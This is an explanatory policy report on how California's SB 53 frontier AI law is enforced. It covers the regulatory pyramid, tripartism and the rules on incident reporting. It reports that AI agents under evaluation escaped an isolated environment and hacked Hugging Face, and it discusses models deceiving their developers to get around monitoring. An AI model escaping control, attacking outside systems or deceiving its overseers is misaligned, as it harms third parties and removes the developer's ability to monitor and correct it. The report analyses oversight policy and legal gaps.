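# Whistleblowers, incident reports and watchdogs in the enforcement of frontier AI law

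## The enforcement pyramid, third parties and California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The largest developers must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and then do what they published. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish certain employees for going to the authorities.

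When a company breaks a frontier AI law such as California's SB 53, an official has to find out and then decide how hard to respond. SB 53 provides no inspectors, so officials rely on employees, the companies' own incident reports and watchdogs, which are outside groups that compare what developers do with what they promised or what the law requires. A large test of this arrangement came in July 2026, when AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

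### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of how hard a regulator should respond is *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres of Yale and John Braithwaite of the Australian National University. At the time, some people wanted to remove regulation and others wanted to enforce it more strictly. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that persuasion and punishment each sometimes work and sometimes backfire, so a regulator should start gently and choose its next step based on how the firm behaves.

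They drew this as a pyramid. Van der Heijden (2020) describes its levels in *Responsive regulation in practice*, a research review written for regulators. At the wide base, the regulator explains what a rule is for and tries to persuade the firm to follow it. If that fails, the regulator escalates to harsher responses, such as sending warning letters or seeking civil penalties. At the top are criminal penalties and the loss of the firm's licence, which is a form of incapacitation because the firm can no longer carry on the activity. Most cases should never get far up the pyramid. According to Braithwaite, firms cooperate at the base because they can see that the regulator can escalate to "the tough stuff".

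Each step up the pyramid requires more evidence of a breach than the one before. If a developer has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before its staff use it widely, an official needs no evidence to telephone and ask how the testing is going. To send a warning letter, the official has to identify a model that went untested. To win a civil penalty, the state must prove the lapse in court, where the developer's lawyers will dispute it. Anything harsher would require a serious or repeated breach. The official also has to know whether the last step worked, because the theory calls for a harsher response only after a milder one has failed. Without that knowledge, the authority may go on trusting a firm that cheats or punish a compliant one. A firm that expects nobody to find out has little reason to fear the penalties at the top of the pyramid, however severe. Officials start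 to act when they receive a signal, which is any information suggesting that a developer broke a duty or had a dangerous incident.

It is less clear how well the pyramid works in practice. Van der Heijden narrowed 1,012 journal articles to 65 that assessed how well responsive regulation performs, 30 of them by direct observation. According to the review, it is still unknown whether the approach does better, on average, than the ones it replaces. Braithwaite is more confident and cites a list of favourable studies. The pyramid is probably more useful as a way to consider what an authority could do next than as a proven method.

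The same book proposes tripartism, which would make public interest groups a third party to regulation, alongside the agency and the firm. Braithwaite argues that money will capture and corrupt a regulator that deals only with business. A third party may also know things that the agency does not.

### What SB 53 requires

Ayres and Braithwaite used the term "enforced self-regulation" for schemes in which firms write their own rules and the state publicly ratifies and enforces them. SB 53 is close to this, except that the state does not ratify the rules.

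SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly and undergo annual third-party audits, as Moses recounts in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 put that group's recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

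The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, bases developers' duties on training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

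Most of these duties turn on one term, catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
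- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The term also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The definition is hard to meet and has some odd results. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, points out that a cyberattack at a human's direction falls outside the definition, however large the attack. Hundreds of deaths from one model might also fall outside it if they came at different times and in different ways, because no single incident caused them.

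The central duty of a large frontier developer is to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which it judges a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer decides what the framework says on each matter and doesn't need government approval for it. It must review the framework at least once a year and may change it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

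A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The report gives basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers don't have to publish a report for a model that they keep in-house or share with outsiders mainly for testing.

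Large developers follow a separate and more private procedure for internal use of their models. They send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that both the California law and its New York counterpart leave developers a great deal of discretion over what these reports contain.

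Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, of which the statute lists four kinds, to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made in good faith and reasonable at the time is exempt. Nor may they stop covered employees from reporting a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

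| Duty | Who bears it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | The public |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
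| No false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No set recipient |
| No false statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers | No set recipient |
| No silencing of or retaliation against covered employees | All frontier developers | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company |
| Anonymous internal reporting process | Large frontier developers | The company, including its officers and directors |

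Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under SB 53, and only the Attorney General can seek them. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

### Who is covered

SB 53 creates no public register of covered companies, and outside estimates conflict. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Brookings estimated that the law covered about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also said that no existing model met the threshold. Both of Brookings' claims can be true only if all of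 these companies had already begun training models far larger than any they had finished.

The companies' own declarations are a better guide. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect and counts itself among frontier developers. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and says in the document that this is its framework under the California law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, including Amazon, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. But companies began publishing those policies voluntarily, and having one doesn't show that a company has passed 10^26 operations. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are covered by their own account, and LawAI considers xAI a frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are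 probably covered too, though the evidence for them is weaker.

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep an older voluntary policy alongside the framework that SB 53 requires. These policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, may contain promises that go beyond the legal framework. This matters to anyone trying to catch a breach, because a company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy has not, by that alone, failed to comply with its framework under SB 53.

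The number of covered companies will probably grow. Epoch AI, which tracks the computing used to train models, warns that a fixed threshold will cover a large number of models unless it is raised over time. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies they cover. Outsiders often can't do so now, because a company knows better than anyone how much computing its training used. A watchdog that accuses a company of breaking SB 53 must first show that the law applies to it.

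### Why the law depends on outside information

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim.

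SB 53 sets out what developers are trusted to do in much more detail than how their compliance is verified. The developer writes the rules, runs the tests, keeps the logs and makes the first judgment on whether an event was a reportable incident. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 gives no agency the power to enter a company and inspect it. A newer California law, SB 813, covers outside auditors, but as Moses notes, developers are not required to undergo an audit.

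*Senate Bill No. 53* makes it a violation for a developer to depart from its own framework, but what counts as a departure remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Even someone with a full view of a company's conduct might therefore be unable to tell whether it complied. A promise to test "every model for two weeks" is much easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" testing, which gives developers that write their own rules some reason to prefer vague promises.

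The lawsuit against OpenAI suggests roughly how much can stay inside a company. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the attack, and that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. Many of the 80 may also not have been reportable under SB 53. But if the figures are right, about two thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record, and the state learned the larger number through an investigation, which needs some reason to start.

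### Three channels and where they lead

Information about a breach can reach the outside by way of incident reports, employees or watchdogs, and each of these leads somewhere different.

Developers and members of the public can file incident reports with Cal OES, which must review those from developers and may review those from the public. LawAI observes that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 permits it to pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but does not require it to send any to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the law's penalties.

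SB 53 protects covered employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, to a federal authority or to superiors inside the company. California's older whistleblower law protects other employees if they report a violation. A covered employee may also report a danger that involves no legal violation, but LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

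Watchdogs speak to the public, and can compare a company's framework with its transparency report, or either one with the company's visible conduct. They have much less to work with than the state does, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 Cal OES and the Attorney General must produce annual reports on the incidents and employee reports they have reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A watchdog that finds a breach cannot sue for the penalties under SB 53, so it has to persuade the Attorney General to sue or hope that publicity will lead the company to comply.

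California's ability to escalate against a developer therefore depends on three steps, any of which may fail: a breach must produce a signal, the signal must reach someone with the power to respond, and the recipient must act.

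## How tripartism is supposed to work, and what its critics say

A regulator that relies on persuasion needs a good working relationship with the firms it regulates. That relationship can turn into capture, in which officials come to care more about the firm's interests than about the law they enforce. Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism to keep the relationship while avoiding capture. They first argued for it in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), a year before their book.

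### The game between the firm and the agency

They started from a model of pollution control by the political scientist John Scholz. In the model, a firm that emits sulphur can either cooperate, by cutting pollution in whatever way works best, or evade the rules. The agency can either be flexible and overlook technical violations, or enforce every rule to the letter. The table gives the yearly results in Scholz's example.

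| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency removes 25 more tons by enforcing to the letter whatever the firm does. If both do so, they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Firms fear the outcome in the top right cell, where a firm invests in a cleaner production method and the agency then insists that it also install the scrubber that the rules require.

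Cooperation can be the better choice when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. A firm that starts to evade saves $1 million in the first year, but pays $1 million more in every later year than if it had cooperated, because the agency is no longer flexible. With Scholz's figures, the firm does better by cooperating as long as it values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today, after allowing for the chance that there will be no next year. The same threshold applies to the agency.

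Cooperation therefore depends on the two sides expecting to meet again. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite fits this account. Agencies prosecuted less when they regulated few companies or a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many of their inspectors had worked in the industry.

But capture would produce the same pattern. A firm gains more from winning over an inspector who will be back next year, and a corrupt inspector can collect a bribe on every visit. Repeated meetings also let each side find out, at little risk, whether the other will keep a corrupt bargain. This is why people looking for corruption in a police force start with the squads that deal regularly with gambling and prostitution rather than those that chase burglars.

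Governments usually try to prevent capture by rotating staff, limiting officials' discretion, or making one agency cover many industries. Ayres and Braithwaite object that these measures also prevent cooperation. An inspector and a factory's managers have little reason to build trust if they will never meet again. An official who must follow the rulebook can't accept a cleaner production method in place of a scrubber, which rules out the best outcome in the table.

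### What a third party adds

Tripartism leaves the officials in place, with their discretion, and adds someone to watch them. Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group three rights:

- The group and all its members can see all the information that the regulator has.
- The group has a seat at the table when the firm and the agency negotiate.
- The group can sue or prosecute under the regulatory statute on the same terms as the regulator.

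They had in mind the enforcement of laws that a legislature has already passed. They thought a single group would be too narrow a basis for public participation in writing the rules.

Workplace safety is their simplest example. An elected union representative would accompany the inspector around the site, attend the meeting at the end of the inspection and receive a copy of the report. If the inspector then failed to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative could pursue the matter with the same legal standing as the inspector. Most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws roughly along these lines. They warn that legal rights won't be enough for a group with no power base and no information of its own, so the state may have to pay for lawyers and technical advisers.

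The group can take the firm to court or make trouble for an agency that lets the firm off. In the model, the firm must therefore win over both the agency and every group that has the right to sue, because a single uncaptured group can still bring a case. Suppose that it costs $500,000 to win over each of them, and that a firm now paying $3 million could get away with paying $1 million. Capturing the agency alone would bring a profit of $1.5 million. If the firm must also win over three groups, the cost rises to $2 million and the profit disappears. Some activists can't be bought at any price. The paper gives the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, whom only a foolish company would try to bribe.

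Tripartism might also make it easier for an agency to be tough. Officials who want to stay on good terms with a firm can tell it that they must penalize it or the group will go to court and embarrass everyone. Some regulators already do something similar without tripartism, by leaking information to groups that they know will pressure them to act.

### Who guards the guardian

A firm can try to capture a public interest group too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose to guard against this by making the group's position contestable, meaning that others can take it away, because any body appointed to watch the group would itself need watching. They borrowed the idea from economics, where a company with few competitors may still keep its prices low if a new rival could easily enter the market. Similarly, a negotiator who goes easy on a firm risks losing the job to a rival within the group, and the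 group risks losing its seat to another group. Rivals can challenge the negotiator only if they know what deals the negotiator has made, so the right to information extends to all members.

This doesn't require most members to pay attention. One of the paper's authors had headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which sent representatives to many government committees. Few consumers read the representatives' reports, but some staff and former representatives did, and they occasionally forced a representative out. According to *Tripartism*, the federation could staff only about 50 committees on technical standards at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes, so that the committee knew a representative might still turn up.

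The comparison with markets is weaker than it first appears. The authors concede that few real markets are contestable, and they cite several studies that rejected the idea for American airline routes. They reply that this is not evidence about politics. That may be true, but then the economic theory is not evidence that contestability will work in politics either. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite 2005) later described an arrangement in which the guardians form a circle and each holds all the others accountable. This leaves no guardian unwatched, but it needs several capable organizations, and Braithwaite notes that poorer countries tend to have fewer of them.

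A group could also be too aggressive. An environmental group that cares only about sulphur would gain 25 tons by suing a firm that was already cooperating, but firms that expect to be sued anyway have no reason to cooperate. Fighting may also benefit the group. An environmental group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory, and union leaders sometimes win more votes by fighting and losing than by settling.

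Ayres and Braithwaite think much of this zeal comes from being shut out. A group that lacks information can't tell whether a firm is cooperating or evading. In Scholz's example, strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whether the firm cooperates or evades, so the group may as well press for it. A group excluded from negotiations also has little reason to think about the next round. Once it has the information and expects to be back next year, it can play tit-for-tat like the firm and the agency. If it still sues a cooperative firm, it will have to persuade a judge against the evidence of both.

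This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the main trade union confederations in Australia and Sweden, which were powerful and generally preferred cooperation to symbolic victories. For the Australian one, they rely largely on what one of them saw over four years at meetings of a government advisory council. Scholz, by contrast, compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker, and that poor enforcement may cause complaints. They also call the right to complain a "pale form" of participation. Their objections are reasonable, but if the study didn't measure tripartism, it can't support their theory either.

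### Why some capture is desirable

In the sulphur game, the agency counts only the tons removed and gives no weight to what the firm pays. But the firm's costs are also costs to society. If the firm persuades the agency to take them into account, the result can be better or worse than before. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three cases, which look like this with Scholz's numbers:

- **Efficient capture:** The two sides were fighting and now cooperate. Removal rises from 75 tons to 100, and the firm's costs fall from $3 million to $2 million.
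- **Zero-sum capture:** The two sides were fighting, and now the agency tolerates evasion. Removal falls from 75 tons to 50, and the firm's costs fall from $3 million to $1 million.
- **Inefficient capture:** The two sides were cooperating, and now the agency tolerates evasion. Removal falls from 100 tons to 50, and the firm's costs fall from $2 million to $1 million.

Efficient capture is good because the air is cleaner and the firm saves money. Inefficient capture is bad. Despite its name, zero-sum capture can have a positive or negative net effect. In this example, it is a net loss if 25 tons of sulphur do more than $2 million of harm. Either way, it rewards a cheating firm over an honest one.

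The same sympathy for the firm can lead to any of these results. Suppose that removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public, and that the firm loses $2 million whether the agency turns on it for cooperating or punishes it for evading. An agency that gives the firm's interests more than a third of the total weight will do neither. Above that threshold, it treats honest firms fairly but also fails to punish dishonest ones, so the firm will choose to cheat. With other numbers, there can be a range of weights in which only efficient capture occurs, but such a range is not guaranteed.

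Ayres and Braithwaite hope that professional culture can separate the two. Officials and public interest groups would look down on a colleague who turned on a cooperative firm as much as on one who let a cheat go. Ideally the firm would change as well. Ayres and Braithwaite favour "mutual capture", in which each side gives the other's interests as much weight as its own. A firm that did so would not want to evade, since evasion saves it $1 million and, at the price assumed above, does $2 million of harm. The case for capture is therefore strongest when capture is mutual, but that requires much more than reasonable officials.

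The model also can't explain what is wrong with a bribe that leads to a good result. If a firm pays an inspector to stop making pointless demands, both the firm and the public may be better off. The paper still condemns the bribe, on the grounds that how officials reach their decisions matters as well as the results. That judgment has to come from outside the model.

### Objections

*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 essay in *Critical Review*, argued that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take seriously enough the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups". It concluded that their proposals were unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

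The book anticipates some of this. It discusses leaders of public interest groups who serve a political party or their own careers, and it relies on members to replace them. It also acknowledges that capture may involve no lobbying at all, because officials dislike conflict or have come to believe that what is good for General Motors is good for America. But the model assumes that an uncaptured group shares the law's aims. Real groups have interests of their own, which can coincide with the firm's. In the book's own example, Australian car makers and their unions had long worked together to keep tariffs high at the expense of consumers. The book held out no hope that one consumer representative on the industry's governing body would change this, only that consumers would sometimes find allies and win. The critic seems largely right on this point.

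It is also unclear who should speak for the public. Ayres and Braithwaite decline to define the public interest, and suggest choosing for each law the group best able to fight for the interest that the law protects. That group may well be selfish. An association of car rental firms might be a good guardian of car quality, and flour millers might be the best check on a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. Some laws have no obvious candidate, and Ayres and Braithwaite struggle to find one for corporate tax. *Tripartism* mentions two proposals for choosing fairly. Political parties could state in their election platforms which groups they would empower, or every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group, and the state would favour the groups that collected the most.

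Their main reply is that the group doesn't have to represent the public perfectly. When an agency bargains with a firm alone, the agency starts from what the law requires and the firm from something less, so they end up below the legal standard. A group that asks for more than the law requires will pull the result back up. They argue that it would push the result further above the legal standard than it had been below only if it had as much power as the firm and its demands were more than twice as far from that standard as the firm's. They consider this very unlikely. The argument is good when the firm is stronger than the group, but it depends on the agency itself wanting to apply the law as written.

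The paper proposing tripartism describes its case as "purely theoretical" and says the proposal is not ready to be put into practice. It does not estimate the cost. The Australian state of Victoria had 14,000 workplace safety representatives and 200 government inspectors, and the paper leaves it to later research to find out whether such an arrangement was worth the money. As a first test, it chooses nursing homes, whose residents are among the least powerful people in society and are often afraid to complain. If elected residents' councils could make tripartism work there, it could probably work elsewhere.

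### The evidence so far

There is still too little direct evidence to say whether tripartism works. The studies that van der Heijden reviewed covered 24 separate examples of responsive regulation in practice. Of these, 19 involved escalating enforcement and only two involved a form of tripartism.

Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a related arrangement, an American programme studied by Joseph Rees, in which committees of managers and workers took over much of the safety inspection at their own sites. The programme's designers believed that enforcing the official rules could prevent only 40 to 60 percent of the injuries that led to lost working time. The committees usually agreed on a practical solution within minutes, whether or not a rule required it. When they disagreed, management would concede only what the rules required, and the workers had to accept this. One worker described a manager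 who announced decisions without giving reasons. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that weak or apathetic groups are a bigger problem than zealous ones.

In his literature review *What should governments take into account when they consider to involve private parties in regulation?*, Mascini reaches a similar conclusion about citizens and campaign groups. He describes Neil Gunningham's comparison of three environmental schemes in Australia. In one, local residents helped draw up and monitor plans to reduce a factory's pollution, and the government could step in if the parties failed to agree or missed their goals. Pollution fell and residents came to trust the factory more. Another scheme relied on voluntary cooperation, with few sanctions available to the government, and failed. It was too early to judge the third. The sample is small, but it suggests that an outside group achieves more when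 the state is ready to back it up.

Mascini also finds that outside groups are selective. Residents complain about smells more readily than about pollution they can't detect. When Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar oil platform at sea, Greenpeace campaigned against Shell but not against Exxon, which co-owned the platform. And when Dutch authorities named companies that had formed cartels, hardly anyone cared. An invitation to talks with a company also carries risks for a group, because the company can often set the agenda. If the group accepts, it may find it hard to criticize the company later, and if it refuses, it may lose what influence it had.

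### The difference between informing and compelling

Of the three rights in the proposal, only the right to sue lets the group force a response the agency doesn't want to give. A group that can only supply information depends on someone else to act.

Information is still valuable when the agency is willing to act but doesn't know what is happening. An inspector who visits a nursing home once a year can't easily check whether it has kept a promise to stop serving cold food, but the residents find out at every meal. *Tripartism* points out that third parties can provide the evidence of violations that justifies moving up the pyramid. A captured agency may do nothing with that evidence, in which case the group that supplied it can go to the public. This worked against Shell, which eventually dismantled the Brent Spar on land, but the Dutch cartels show that it works only if people are outraged.

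Some rights fall between informing a regulator and compelling it to enforce the law. *Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation* (1993), a review essay on the book, notes that the American workplace safety agency must respond when workers request an inspection in writing. A worker can therefore make the agency look into a problem, but the agency still decides what to do about it.

A group with the right to sue can do so without the agency's consent. Ayres and Braithwaite expect that it would rarely sue, because court cases are expensive and it can achieve more by helping to shape the original agreement. But they argue that the firm and the agency will take the group seriously in negotiations only if it could go to court afterwards.

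The law can also pay people to sue. In a qui tam action, a private person brings a case on the state's behalf and keeps part of the money. English law relied on such cases in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and the United States later revived them to catch companies that defraud the government, which led to a surge of suits against defence contractors. Braithwaite suggests using them when public enforcement fails, with 25 percent of the penalty going to the person who sues. He expects that person will usually be a senior whistleblower, who would then have the power to act on what they know about the company's conduct.

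Private lawsuits may partly replace public enforcement, though. Heyes and Oestreich (2017) describe an earlier model of an environmental regulator and a campaign group, in which citizens' lawsuits lead the regulator to monitor firms more but punish them less. If real agencies respond this way, giving a group the right to sue would make violations easier to detect but would increase total punishment by less than the number of new lawsuits suggests.

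## Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES even if the developer broke no other rule. The developer knows the most about the event, so its report could be the most useful information the state receives. But the developer is also the first to judge whether an event fits the legal definition, which is narrow.

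### What counts as a critical safety incident

Summaries of SB 53 disagree about whether property damage can make an event reportable. Some quote wording that includes it, while others mention only death or bodily injury. Both wordings are in the act, because the California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" twice. The definition that governs reports to Cal OES is in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, and it covers four kinds of event:

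- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to several further conditions.

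The other definition, in the Labor Code, helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules cover. Under that definition, unauthorized access to weights is also an incident if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". If criminals steal a model and use it to wipe a company's records, the theft is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the developer doesn't have to report it to Cal OES unless it also hurts somebody or causes a catastrophe.

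Property damage makes an incident reportable only at the scale of a catastrophic risk, which means more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of equipment without injuring anyone, the damage would not make the escape reportable.

A theft of weights or a loss of control becomes reportable only after it has killed or injured someone, although a single minor injury is enough. A catastrophic risk must also have caused some harm before it is reportable, but how much is less clear. The statute defines such a risk by a high threshold of possible deaths, injuries or damage, but its definition of an incident refers only to "harm". A cautious developer might report any harm from a danger that it had classed as catastrophic. Another could argue that the risk hasn't materialized until the harm reaches the threshold. The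 second reading seems closer to the text.

### The conditions on deception

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone comes to harm. It has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The model used deceptive techniques.
2. It used them against its own developer.
3. It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
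5. The manner in which it happened demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Many alarming events would fail at least one of these conditions. For example, an agent may leave its test environment through an unguarded opening without deceiving anyone, or a model may trick another company's security software rather than its own developer.

The exception for evaluations is sensible, because developers deliberately test whether their models will deceive them and would otherwise have to report their own experiments. But its scope is uncertain. If a model misled its developer during a test of hacking skill, the exception might not apply, because that test is not designed to elicit deception.

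The last condition gives developers the most room for interpretation. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for the increase in risk or how large the increase must be. If a model conceals one action from a monitor, its developer could reasonably doubt that this changes the chance of 50 deaths. The same event might look more serious to an outsider who knew it was the tenth such event that year.

The statute also leaves "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" undefined. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticizing a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, compared the framework's use of "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. California does have a definition in force. In August 2026, a Cal OES official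 applied it to the attack on Hugging Face and told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### How the definition became narrower

An earlier version of the bill would have covered more incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that legislators made in September 2025 to meet opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries for Cal OES.

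The committee's description of the system's purpose doesn't fit the definition that resulted from these changes. It wrote that reporting should let people identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". It gave the discovery that a model had helped develop a bioweapon as an example of an event that a developer must report urgently. But if nobody has released the weapon, it's hard to see which kind of incident this would be, because no one has been killed or injured and the model may not have deceived anyone. One could argue that the weapon's existence is itself a harm, but a developer might dispute that.

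One argument for the narrower wording is that a company can usually tell whether someone died, while people can easily disagree about what might have happened. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill would impose steep penalties for possible paperwork errors, according to the Assembly committee's floor analysis. A vague duty to report potential harms would have made that worry more serious. The deception category still has much of that vagueness because it requires a judgment about whether risk has increased.

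### From discovery to report

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that monitors its models badly may discover an incident months late, or never, without missing the deadline.

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority. The Assembly committee explained that these bodies can respond faster than Cal OES, and that the developer must still report to Cal OES within 15 days. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a reportable incident, so it is most likely to matter when an incident has already hurt someone and may hurt more people.

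A report to Cal OES must give:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons that it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They asked for flexibility and for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing penalties. The objection to the deadline is weaker when the initial report is this short. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. It also doesn't have to explain what caused the incident, who was harmed, or what it has done to prevent another one, so Cal OES could receive a report that complies fully with the law and still not know whether the danger has passed.

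Developers file incident reports through an online portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of Cal OES. Members of the public can also submit reports there in confidence, according to Cal OES's web page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had argued for a similar mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. The Governor's working group also wanted mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

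The public's right to report is probably weaker in practice than it looks. Anyone filing the form must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and an outsider can seldom know whether a model deceived its developer or was large enough to fall under SB 53. The victim of a cyberattack would be better placed than most because it has its own logs. Employees could presumably use the portal too, but SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not list Cal OES among the recipients to whom a covered employee can safely report.

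### What Cal OES keeps confidential

Large frontier developers use the same portal to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES could learn of dangers from these summaries long before any harm occurs, for example if a company's own AI agents had started to get around its monitoring. But the law requires only a summary, so a developer could describe its general level of risk without mentioning any particular event.

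SB 53 also gives Cal OES less to do with the summaries than with incident reports. The office must review developers' incident reports but has no such duty for summaries. The statute expressly permits Cal OES to pass on incident reports and covered employees' reports, but that provision doesn't mention summaries. The office must also limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The trade groups had argued that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might try to steal them, so the strict limits address a real concern. But these rules may make the document most likely to contain an early warning the hardest to share with an official who could respond.

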